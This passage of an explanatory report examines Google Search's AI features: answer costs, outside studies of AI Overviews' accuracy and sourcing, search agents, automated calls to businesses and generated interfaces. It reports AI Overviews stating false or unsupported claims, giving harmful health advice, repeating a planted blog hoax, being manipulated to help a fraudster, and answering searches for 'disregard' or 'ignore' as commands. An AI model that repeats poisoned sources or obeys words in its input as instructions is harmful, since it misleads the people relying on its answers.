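Reading accounts for about four-fifths of the cost in this example, so the total depends heavily on how much text Search passes to the model. Reading all of Dean's 117 documents, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost about 17.6 cents. Reasoning also adds to the cost, because developers pay the writing price for the tokens a model generates while working out its answer. At the 3.5 Flash price, 2,000 reasoning tokens would add 1.8 cents.

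Google's own cost will be different. The company runs the models on its own chips and does not pay its list prices, which are set for outside customers and can include a profit. It can also send easy questions to a smaller model and reuse earlier work for common ones. But the example leaves out the cost of planning the fan-out, running the searches and maintaining the index.

List prices are also a poor guide to how Google's costs change over time. The price for reading a million tokens rose from 30 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50 cents with Gemini 3 Flash, as Android Authority reported, and then to $1.50 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Meanwhile, Google has reported that its cost to produce an AI answer has fallen.

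## How often are the AI answers wrong?

In the best-known test, in early 2026, AI Overviews correctly answered about nine in ten short factual questions. They did worse on long health questions in September, and the pages they linked to often did not support their answers. AI Mode has had much less outside testing, and nobody appears to have published an accuracy test of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, AI Mode's default model since November.

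### Five kinds of error

Testers counted different things as errors, so their percentages are hard to compare. Five kinds come up:

- A false statement. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, according to a New York Times article that also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The museum opened on 11 May 1986.
- A statement that the linked pages do not support, even if it is true. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, give the example of an overview that named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival. None of its linked pages mentioned AXS.
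- An outdated fact. In tests that simulated a child in crisis, Google's AI gave a helpline that no longer exists, according to Fowler, in *Google’s AI Search is failing kids*.
- A misread question. In May 2026, people who looked up the word "disregard" got a chatbot's reply to an instruction instead of a definition.
- A poor source repeated faithfully. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his blog. A day later Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited his win.

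Opening the links would expose only some of these errors. In the Marley case, the reader would have found a Facebook post with no opening date, an inexact travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. In the hot-dog case, the linked page would have confirmed the made-up claim. Sometimes the overview contradicts a correct source. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list, which includes him, but said there was no record of his induction.

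Google told the Times that its spam protections also cover the AI features, and that most examples of manipulation involve "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That is a fair description of the hot-dog test. In September, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported another case in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. An Oregon man and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women, and the FBI says he used manipulated AI Overviews to pass as an NFL player. Google's description fits this case less well, because looking up a new acquaintance is an ordinary search.

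### Short factual questions

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested the accuracy of AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

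Gemini 3 gave correct answers more often than the older model, but the pages it linked to fully supported those answers less often. The share of correct answers with information that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of all the overviews from Gemini 3 were both correct and fully supported.

GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own AI model, HallOumi++, compared each sentence with the linked text. People checked a small sample of the verdicts, including those on 25 accurate overviews. The accuracy score covers only the fact the question asked for, so an overview with the right date and a mistake in the next sentence still passed. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it benefited from the publicity.

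Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. This answers the first objection fairly well, but not the second. Everyday searches probably include many easier questions, which would lower the error rate, but they also include questions with no single short answer, which SimpleQA leaves out.

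The Decoder also noted that the test did not establish whether ordinary search results would have given people better answers. Some evidence suggests that searching improves the model's accuracy. Google's own analysis found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company said AI Overviews were more accurate than the model on its own.

### What a small error rate means at Google's scale

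If 5% of AI answers contained one error each, a billion answers would contain 50 million errors. Halving the rate would still leave 25 million. The 5% figure is hypothetical.

The Times made a similar calculation from the February result and got tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this assumes every search produces an AI Overview. In the sample Xu and colleagues collected, only 13.7% of searches did. At that share, the total would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

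Even the lower number, 13.7%, is rough, because it comes from trending US searches, most of them short phrases about sport or entertainment. Searches phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. People who ask Google full-sentence questions therefore see far more AI answers, and presumably more mistakes.

### Do the linked pages support the answers?

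Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They collected 7,583 AI Overviews and split them into separate factual claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the linked pages. The results were:

- 84.6% had explicit support.
- 4.4% had support in vaguer terms.
- 1.4% had linked pages that contradicted each other.
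- 2.7% conflicted with a linked page.
- 7.0% had no support in any linked page.

The last three groups add up to 11.0% of claims. In one example, an overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a linked page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11.0%. The researchers did not read linked pages on social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather answers also looked worse than they were, because the forecast had often changed by the time the researchers saved the page. However, the researchers tested only whether overviews match their sources, so a false claim that appears in a source, such as Germain's hot-dog title,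 would have counted as supported.

Only 11% of claims in the Washington University sample were unsupported, far below Oumi's figure, partly because Oumi counted whole answers rather than individual claims. The average overview in the sample had about 13 claims, and a single unsupported one means the overview is not fully supported. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. The other 58% is close to the 56% that Oumi found among correct answers.

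The two tests differ more on individual claims, with 89% supported in the university's test and 67% in the start-up's. A likely reason is that Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole of every linked page. A reader who follows a link and looks at the highlighted passage is checking the answer in a way closer to Oumi's test.

Better sources may not solve the problem, because Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the linked sites had little to do with whether the claims matched them. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. The first three ordinary links, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the sites in the overviews.

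### Health questions

The most detailed health test is also one of the few done since the May overhaul. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors wrote a marking scheme for each question. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

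Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score does not mean that almost half of the statements were false. The marking schemes were also designed for chatbot answers somewhat longer than an AI Overview, which makes the completeness score harsher than it should be.

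For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one of them. Google did better on emergencies. Of 413 questions that called for urgent care, 94.9% got an answer that told the person to seek help with the right urgency, and about 21 did not.

GPT-4.1 applied the marking schemes, and no doctor read the overviews for this study. In a separate sample, GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades slightly more closely than the doctors' grades matched one another. That makes it a reasonable grader, but also suggests that doctors often disagree about what counts as a good answer.

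Here too, the linked pages often didn't support the statements that cited them. After correcting for mistakes by their checking model, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation, with a margin from 45% to 69%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its linked pages advised. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no link. Overviews for high-risk questions were the most likely to have no sources, at 17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

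Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the others, and those without any sources scored about the same as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and then look for matching links, but they cannot tell which from their data. Links under a health answer are therefore little reason to trust it.

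These results look much worse than those of Xu and colleagues, who found that 94.8% of claims about health were supported, the highest share for any subject. But that figure comes from only 74 overviews for trending searches. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often described a complicated situation. But the Northwestern researchers' main conclusions held when they looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer.

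An earlier study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the vast majority of the overviews in that study left out basic medical safeguards.

Reporters have found answers that could do serious harm. In January, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) described an overview that told pancreatic cancer patients to avoid high-fat foods. Standard advice is the reverse, and specialists thought the overview could make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another overview wrongly listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. These examples show that dangerous answers occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

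Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews linked to reputable sources, as Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reported. It also said AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it had long shown above other results, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). Within days, Google removed some of the summaries. Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that false information about liver function tests could have led people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy.

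Google has also said that AI Overviews tell people when it's important to get expert advice or check the information. Gregory found in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company plays down those warnings.

### What is known about AI Mode

The main outside test of AI Mode is a child-safety assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Its report, *Google Search* (2026), published in July, gave AI Overviews and AI Mode the group's lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk". The testers ran more than 2,600 interactions, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026).

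The testers found that both features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reported that both also treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. When the testers pasted in homework, Google's AI always supplied answers, some of them inconsistent or made up. The assessment was designed to find risks to children, so it doesn't show how often AI Mode is wrong for everyone else.

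Google said the prompts did not reflect typical use and that it could not reproduce many of the results. The first point limits how far the findings apply. The second is weaker, because the same search can produce a different answer seconds later, so Google may fail to reproduce an answer that a child would have seen. A cancer charity noticed such changes during the Guardian's investigation, and the Times said they make AI Overviews hard to test.

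The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a large study of AI answers to news questions in October 2025. It tested the Gemini assistant rather than Search, so its results do not show how often the AI answers in Search are wrong.

### Failures around the May launch

On 22 May 2026, three days after Google announced the new Search, people noticed that AI Overviews could not define certain words. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported that searches for "disregard", "ignore" and "remember" got replies that treated the word as a command. The Verge (2026) reported that the reply to "ignore" began "Message received! I'm here and ready to help".

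Google said AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix soon. It also said the responses were unrelated to the new updates, according to Business Insider's *Google Overview Is Happy to 'Stop' Defining Words* (2026). That same afternoon, Google stopped showing an overview for "disregard" and put news stories about the problem at the top instead. The change hid the fault for that one word but did not show that Google had fixed it. By late August, overviews for definitions were common again.

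Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) noted that the mistake was harmless compared with AI Overviews' 2024 advice to put glue on pizza. It was still embarrassing, since Search had handled dictionary lookups well for years.

Another error that people shared that spring predated the launch. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) reported that in January 2026, AI Overviews wrongly stated that 2027 was not next year. Futurism reproduced one version that correctly gave the current year as 2026 but then put 2028 before 2027.

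The error still appeared after the "disregard" episode. By then, some overviews cited old Instagram and Reddit posts mocking the same wrong answer, according to AIChief.

Google does not appear to have explained the 2027 error. After a similar error in May 2025, when AI Overviews got the current year wrong, a spokesperson said Google was working on an update for "this type of issue", and Android Authority (2025) found that Search was already giving the right year. If that update was meant to cover questions about dates in general, it did not prevent the 2027 error.

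### Which results apply to the current product?

Most of the measurements are older than both Gemini 3.5 Flash, AI Mode's default from May, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, its successor.

| Test | When | Product | Main result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | October 2025 and February 2026 | AI Overviews | 85%, then 91% of answers correct | Gemini 2, then Gemini 3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Published November 2025 | AI Overviews | Medical safeguards mostly missing | Predates Gemini 3.5 Flash |
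| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | AI Overviews | 11.0% of claims unsupported | Predates Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Common Sense Media | Published July 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode | "Unacceptable Risk" for children | Predates Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | AI Overviews | 22.2% of the overviews checked for specific harmful claims made one | Not named; predates Gemini 4 Hydrogen |

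The Guardian's health examples also predate Gemini 3.5 Flash. The September health study is the best guide to AI Overviews since the overhaul, but it covers only one subject and three days. Hydrogen also handles the hardest AI Overview questions, so it may have taken over long health questions like those in that study.

A newer model could well be more accurate, as Gemini 3 was in the SimpleQA test. But the links got worse in that test while the answers got better, which is a reason to check the links separately. Google promised that Hydrogen would handle complicated questions better, though Newsroom America's summary of the announcement includes no accuracy figure.

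## What do the search agents do?

Google's Search agents keep working on a task after the user has typed a request. Information agents monitor a subject on the web and send updates. Other features look for available tables, rooms and appointments, or phone local businesses to ask about prices and times. Calling only works in the United States, and users still have to make any online bookings themselves.

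### How an information agent works

A user starts an information agent by telling AI Mode what to watch for. Li (2026), in *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents*, gives two phrases that set one up: "keep me updated on" and "alert me when". After that, the agent repeats the same cycle:

1. It checks news sites, blogs, forums and social media posts, along with Google's own live data on finance, sport and shopping. The shopping data covers more than 60 billion products, according to the announcement by Stein that Schwartz quotes.
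2. It compares what it finds with the request and decides whether anything relevant has changed.
3. If something has, it writes a summary with links.
4. It sends the summary through the Google app and goes back to checking.

An agent can continue a task after the first alert. In Google's demonstration, a user asked to be alerted whenever their favourite athletes announced sneaker deals. The agent sent one alert about a new shoe from the basketball player A'ja Wilson and another when the shoe went on sale, according to Android Authority.

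Google has explained little about the difficult second step. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents* noted that when the first agents launched in June, Stein did not say how they choose the sources for an update. Google also says the agents check continuously, but does not say how often.

Search probably doesn't write a full AI answer at every check. At list prices, one answer costs roughly 3.7 cents, so checking every 15 minutes would cost about $3.57 a day, or $107 a month, for a single task. That is more than the price of the cheaper Ultra subscription. Google probably uses a less expensive method to spot changes and runs the model only when there is something new to assess.

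### How it differs from Google Alerts

The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep* (2026) described information agents as the next evolution of Google Alerts. Google Alerts emails users when it finds pages that match their keywords, but leaves them to work out whether the pages contain anything new, according to *Google's New Information Agents Monitor Topics and Alert You to Changes*.

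A Google Alert for "two-bedroom apartment Washington" could send a news article about rising rents that contains those words, and miss a listing for a "2BR flat near Dupont Circle". A language model can recognise that the listing is the useful result. It can also combine conditions that are hard to express as keywords, such as a maximum rent and a rule about pets.

One advantage of keywords is that the user can see why a page matched. When an information agent sends nothing, the user can't easily tell whether nothing has happened, the agent didn't find the relevant page, or the model rejected the page as a poor match.

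### Hunting for an apartment

In Google's main example, an apartment hunter lists all their requirements and the agent notifies them when a listing matches. Google did not publish a full request, but one might read: "Alert me when a two-bedroom apartment in Washington, D.C., comes up for no more than $2,800 a month. It must allow dogs and be within ten minutes' walk of a Metro station."

The agent would need to watch property sites and landlords' own pages, and perhaps local forums. Housing is not among the kinds of live data that Google named in its announcement, so this task may depend more on ordinary web pages than a search for sneakers would. Four invented listings show where it could go wrong:

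| Listing | What the agent should do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| $2,700, dogs welcome, six minutes from a station | Send an alert | The property site blocks Google's crawlers, or someone rents the apartment before Google sees the page |
| $2,850, dogs welcome, six minutes from a station | Stay silent, because the rent is $50 too high | The model treats the limit as approximate and sends an alert |
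| $2,750, "pets considered", eight minutes from a station | Send an alert that mentions the doubt about dogs | The model rejects the listing, or reports that it allows dogs |
| $2,600, meets every condition, but the landlord let it last month | Stay silent | The page is still online with a recent date, so the model takes it for a new listing |

Many people would want to hear about the $2,850 apartment, even though it narrowly misses their conditions. They could allow for it by adding something like "up to $2,900 if everything else fits" to the request. But the agent can only apply the conditions it has, and people often don't know how flexible they are until they see a place they like.

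False alerts are annoying, but the user can easily spot them by opening the link and reading the listing. Missed alerts are worse because the user may never learn about them. Someone in a city where apartments are taken within hours should probably also keep checking the property sites.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how often the agents miss changes or send false alerts. Early coverage relied on Google's description and demonstration. Li wrote that faster alerts were the main advantage "on paper", and Android Authority wrote that the agents could be useful if they work as advertised. A test would have to compare the alerts with a list of the real changes. If ten apartments met the request, and the agent reported eight of them along with two unsuitable ones, it would have missed a fifth of the suitable apartments, and a fifth of its alerts would be false. The updates could also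 contain the kinds of errors that testers have found in AI Overviews.

### From information agents to "info monitoring"

Google had promised information agents to both Pro and Ultra subscribers, but the June launch covered only Ultra, which cost $99.99 or $199.99 a month depending on the version. Stein said more people would get access over the summer, but he gave no date for Pro subscribers and did not say whether people without a subscription would get it. The launch included users outside the US, although The Next Web had written that it would be limited to the US.

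When Google opened the feature to everyone on 28 September, Stein called it "info monitoring capabilities" and did not use the word "agent" in the passage Schwartz quotes. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally* (Southern, 2026) also uses the newer term. It isn't clear whether Google has formally renamed the feature or Stein just chose a plainer description.

Search now also suggests things to monitor while people are searching, so they do not need to know the phrases that start an agent. Stein's own suggestions were new restaurants nearby, holiday activities for children, and products that drop in price or come back into stock. A late or missing alert would matter much less in these cases than in apartment hunting.

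Google said in May that people would be able to create, customise and manage several agents, but it does not appear to have published a maximum number of tasks. In June, Google's help page for AI Mode explained how to delete past conversations but did not mention information agents or whether deleting a conversation stops the monitoring that began there. The alerts arrive through the Google app, which may make the feature less useful to people who only use Search in a browser.

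### Booking through Search

Google's example of a booking request is a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night, at a place that serves food late. Search looks for venues that fit, gathers current prices and availability, and shows links to the venues. The user picks one and finishes the booking with the provider, so a room that was free when Search checked could be gone by then.

The feature began with restaurants in August 2025. A user gave a date, time, location and type of food, and AI Mode searched several booking platforms, according to *Understanding Google's AI Mode* by SE Ranking, which sells software for improving sites' positions in search results.

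SE Ranking also tried the feature in *Agentic AI Mode is just a $250 restaurant finder*, whose title refers to the monthly price of the Ultra plan at the time. In the first attempt, AI Mode invented no information, but the reviewer thought it did too little on its own to be called "agentic". OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by comparison, could operate a virtual computer.

A few days later the reviewer repeated the test and got a better result. AI Mode checked availability, sorted the restaurants into categories and started a background task that sent more options later. After a few minutes it had found restaurants with available tables, including one at the chain P.F. Chang's, but the reviewer still had to make the reservation.

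This was one person's experience with an early version, so it is weak evidence of how well the feature works now. In May 2026, Google announced plans to extend booking to many more local services and experiences across the US that summer, with the provider still taking the booking.

### When Google phones a business

Google can phone businesses that do not publish their prices or available appointments online. The technology goes back to Google Duplex, a system Google introduced in 2018 to let AI hold spoken conversations with local businesses, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*.

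Google's current service for calling businesses about prices began in the US in July 2025. For example, a person searching for a dog groomer can choose "Have AI check pricing" and enter the dog's breed, the services they want and a suitable time. According to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*, Google then calls several groomers and sends the results by email or text message. Pro and Ultra subscribers can request more calls, but Google did not specify the limits. *Google's AI Is Calling* (Symes, 2025) lists car repairs, hair salons, dry cleaners, vets, pest control and plumbing among the other early categories.

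After Google calls to check prices, the user still has to choose a business. Google can also book an appointment by phone. It confirms the details with the customer, then calls the business to arrange the time, so the customer does not have to complete anything online. On its help page for businesses, Google also lists calls to ask restaurants how long the wait is for a table.

Google's price checks by phone are available in English to signed-in adults in the US, according to its help page. In April 2026, Google's automated calls for customers worked everywhere in the US except Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. In May, Google announced plans to offer calls in categories such as home repair, beauty and pet care to everyone in the US over the summer. In November, Google began to offer appointment searches and calls through Ask Maps, the AI assistant in Google Maps, according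 to *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* (Southern, 2026).

Each call begins with an announcement that it is automated. One sample on Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts* includes "This is an automated service from Google, and this call is recorded". Google says it avoids calling late at night or early in the morning, and limits repeated calls for the same information. It does not use automated calls to ask businesses to pay or sign up for anything, which may help staff recognise a fraudulent caller.

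A business can opt out by saying so during a call or by changing the settings of its Business Profile, the listing that appears in Search and Maps. Google may still occasionally have a person call to confirm details such as opening hours.

### How businesses respond to the calls

The best available figures come from Invoca (2025), which sells call-tracking software. It found that calls from Google's AI asking businesses for prices quadrupled on its platform between October and November 2025. On average, businesses left 26% of these calls unanswered and gave no price in 48% of those they did answer.

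These figures suggest that about 38% of calls produced a price (74% × 52%). At that rate, a customer could expect about two prices if Google phoned five businesses. Someone who wants to compare more prices may still have to make some calls themselves.

Invoca's figures cover businesses that use its software, and the company benefits if businesses worry about losing calls. The figures also don't show why staff gave no price. Some may have hung up because the caller was a machine, but a plumber often can't quote for a leak without seeing it, whoever is asking. The study predates the expansion Google announced in May.

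Business owners' own accounts are hard to find. In *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (2026), Jason Rosenberg, an AI consultant in Chicago, wrote that he now worries about a call he almost hung up on because the voice was "a little too polite". He advises local businesses not to hang up on such calls, though he also sells an AI receptionist that answers them. When the price calls launched, TechSpot expected that many businesses might be unhappy to receive them. Google argues that the calls are free for businesses and can bring them customers.

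### How Gemini Spark differs

At the same event in May, Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent in the Gemini app. Spark is easy to confuse with information agents because both can keep working in the background. Li wrote that Spark can run a task every 15 minutes, while the Gemini app's older scheduled actions run at most once a day. Google hasn't published a schedule for information agents, which are supposed to send an update as soon as they find something.

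An information agent sends news and links and leaves the user to decide what to do, whereas Google intends Spark to be able to spend money. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026) reports that Google chose Spark as the first of its products to get the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for recording that a user authorised an agent to make a payment.

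The Gemini app can now phone businesses too. Owners of Google's Pixel 11 phone could test this in September, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). On 17 November, Google announced a free release in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, according to Rosenberg. Gemini can therefore make calls for people in the last five countries even where Search does not.

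## How does Search build interfaces and small apps on request?

With generative UI (user interface), Search can answer a question with a small piece of working software. According to Chrome Unboxed, a search for "pH scale" can produce an interactive slider. Southern reported that a follow-up question can produce a new version with citrus fruits plotted on the scale. By December 2026 generative UI was free and widely available, but Google does not appear to have announced a release of the mini apps it promised in May.

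### From a question to a working page

The fullest account of the method is by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative UI*, a Google Research paper that first came out in November 2025. It describes a research system, and the version in Search may differ. One of its examples is a visitor to Singapore who names their hotel and asks for a sightseeing jog of up to 10 kilometres. The system would handle the request roughly like this:

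1. The model works out what kind of tool would suit the question. Here it chooses an interactive map over a list of sights.
2. It searches for the facts it needs, such as the coordinates of the hotel and the sights nearby.
3. It thinks of about a dozen possible features and drops the weak or unverified ones.
4. It writes a complete web page, including the code that draws one to three routes and lets the visitor switch between them.
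5. Small programs correct common mistakes in the code.
6. The visitor's browser runs the page and loads its pictures, which come from image search or from an image generator.

The researchers published the instructions for an early prototype, which are about 3,000 words long. The instructions required the model to build an interactive application even when someone only asked for the time, and to search for facts about people and places instead of relying on memory. But Search usually produces a custom layout, according to Southern, and adds an interactive tool only when the model determines that one would help. As of August, Google had not said which kinds of searches trigger this.

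Writing the code for a page takes much longer and costs more than writing a text answer. If the code came to 10,000 tokens and the text to 800, the model would need about 29 seconds for the code and about two for the text at the reported speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. At the list price of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the code would cost 7.5 cents and the text 0.6 cents.

Ready-made parts would reduce the time and cost. In May, Google described Search as "assembling components" such as tables and graphs, which may mean it uses ready-made parts. The company has not explained how much of each interface the model writes from scratch.

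### What Antigravity contributes

Antigravity is Google's platform for building software with AI agents. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July. A coding agent can plan a program, write it, run it, read the error messages and fix what went wrong, repeating these steps until the program works.

Google said in May that it was bringing Antigravity and the coding abilities of Gemini 3.5 Flash into Search. For example, Search might answer a question about the solar system with a model of the planets moving around the sun (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

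Google has not explained which parts of Antigravity run inside Search. Simple visuals can't depend entirely on Antigravity, because AI Mode already had generative UI six months before the announcement. An agent that tests and repairs its own work would probably help more with tools such as trackers, which have more parts than simple visuals and have to keep working for weeks.

### The fitness tracker

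People need most generated visuals only until they understand a topic like the pH scale. Google intends mini apps for longer tasks, such as planning a wedding or moving house, where people would otherwise repeat the same searches.

Its main example is a fitness tracker. The user describes the routine they want, and Search writes a tracker that draws on reviews, live maps and local data such as the weather. Google gave few other details. Suppose the user wants to run three times a week, and to use a gym when it rains:

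| Part of the tracker | Source | Must it survive between visits? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, buttons and progress chart | Code written by the model | Yes, or the tracker could look different every time |
| Goal of three runs a week | The user | Yes, until the user changes it |
| Record of completed runs | The user | Yes, every entry |
| This evening's weather | Live local data | No, the tracker needs a new forecast |
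| Nearby gyms and their reviews | Live maps and reviews | No, apart from any gym the user has saved |

The record of runs is probably the hardest part to get right. If the user asks in the fifth week to add cycling, the model has to rewrite some of the code without losing or misreading the first four weeks of entries.

The 2026 paper *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* describes Jelly, a system that generates interfaces on demand, starting with a model of the data a task involves. Users can then change the model in plain language or by editing it directly. For a tracker, this would mean defining a "run" before drawing any charts, so that a new chart could still use the old entries.

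Google has not said whether mini apps will work this way, where it will store the entries, or what will happen to them if a subscription ends. It also did not mention connecting mini apps to fitness watches in the announcement, so users may have to type in their runs.

The closest feature already available is Canvas, a side panel in AI Mode. Google opened it to all US users in English in March 2026 (Gülen, 2026, *Google rolls out Canvas in AI Mode to all US users*). Users describe a tool and get a working prototype that includes current information from the web. They can test it, look at the code and ask for changes. One early tester built a dashboard of scholarships with their requirements, deadlines and amounts, according to Google's *Use Canvas in AI Mode to get things done*.

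That dashboard sounds a lot like a mini app, and Google already describes Canvas as a place to organise projects over time, so mini apps may turn out to be a more capable version of Canvas rather than something new.

### How people rated the generated pages

Leviathan and colleagues compared their system's pages with four alternatives: a page made for the same request by a freelance web developer, the top Google result, a chatbot answer with headings and other formatting, and a plain-text chatbot answer. They used 92 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 100 information requests they chose themselves. Two people judged each pair of results and could say they had no preference.

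| Generated page against | LMArena: preferred generated page | LMArena: preferred alternative | Information requests: preferred generated page | Information requests: preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer's page | 35.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.5% |
| Top Google result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% |
| Formatted chatbot answer | 82.8% | 13.9% | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 3.5% |

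The researchers concluded that their pages were at least comparable to the experts' pages in half of cases, counting both wins and ties on the LMArena requests. On the information requests, wins and ties made up 44.5% of cases.

The experts were eighteen freelancers who made the pages for $100 to $130 each, usually in three to five hours, and could use AI tools. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* pointed out that these pages were not the polished tools of an established website.

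The information requests used in the comparison with Google's top result are closer to real searches than the LMArena ones, but they include "maze generator and solver" and "robot vs robot boxing game", which favour a system that can build things. The list also includes "is 897 prime?", which can be answered with "no". The paper gives no separate results for ordinary factual questions.

The people judging the pages did not have to wait for them. The system often took a minute or two to finish a page, though users could start using a partly loaded page in about half that time. Someone who wants a quick answer might prefer plain text to a better page that arrives 30 seconds later.

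More importantly, the study measured which result people preferred, not whether its facts and calculations were right or whether anyone learned more from it, so people could have preferred an attractive page that contained a wrong number.

On the LMArena requests, 29% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's outputs had technical errors, while none from the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 did. The researchers still warn that the models can occasionally produce faulty code. With no errors found in 92 pages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many broken pages at Google's scale.

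The instructions also made a difference, with the full set scoring 57 points higher than a minimal version on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. That gap means the full set would win about 58% of direct comparisons, so the model did almost as well with little guidance.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Search's generated interfaces, and other outside evidence is limited. In *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen welcomed Google's attention to interface design and saw a move from personalising existing interfaces to designing one for each user. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* mentions cognitive gains from generated interfaces in structured tasks with a lot of information, but the remark concerns the field in general.

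### Who can use it, and what it costs

Generative UI came to AI Mode in November 2025 with Gemini 3. Reports differ on whether it required a subscription at first. Southern noted that Google had said wider access to Gemini 3 Pro in the US required a paid plan, but had not said the same of generative UI. It was free in AI Mode worldwide in English by August 2026, when it began to reach AI Overviews.

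Google's post *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) presented the August release mainly as help for students. The release came with practice quizzes and with notebooks that hold lecture slides, articles and earlier AI Mode conversations. The notebooks were available to English speakers in more than 180 countries, but not in the European Economic Area.

Canvas is free in the US, whereas Google plans to offer mini apps to paying subscribers first.

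### What this means for calculators and other simple tools

Search has had a calculator and unit converter for years. A team had to design each tool, which made sense only for tools that huge numbers of people wanted. Generative UI removes that limit, so Google can now also compete with websites that offer narrower tools, such as a calculator for one hobby or trade.

Search Engine Journal argued that the easiest tools to replace are those that apply a public formula to whatever the user types in. A mortgage calculator is a good example. If *P* is the loan, *r* the monthly interest rate and *n* the number of monthly payments, then:

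Monthly payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Monthly payments on a $300,000 loan at 6% a year are $1,799 over 30 years or $2,532 over 15 years. The shorter loan saves about $192,000 in interest. A model can write a page that makes this comparison without using a mortgage site.

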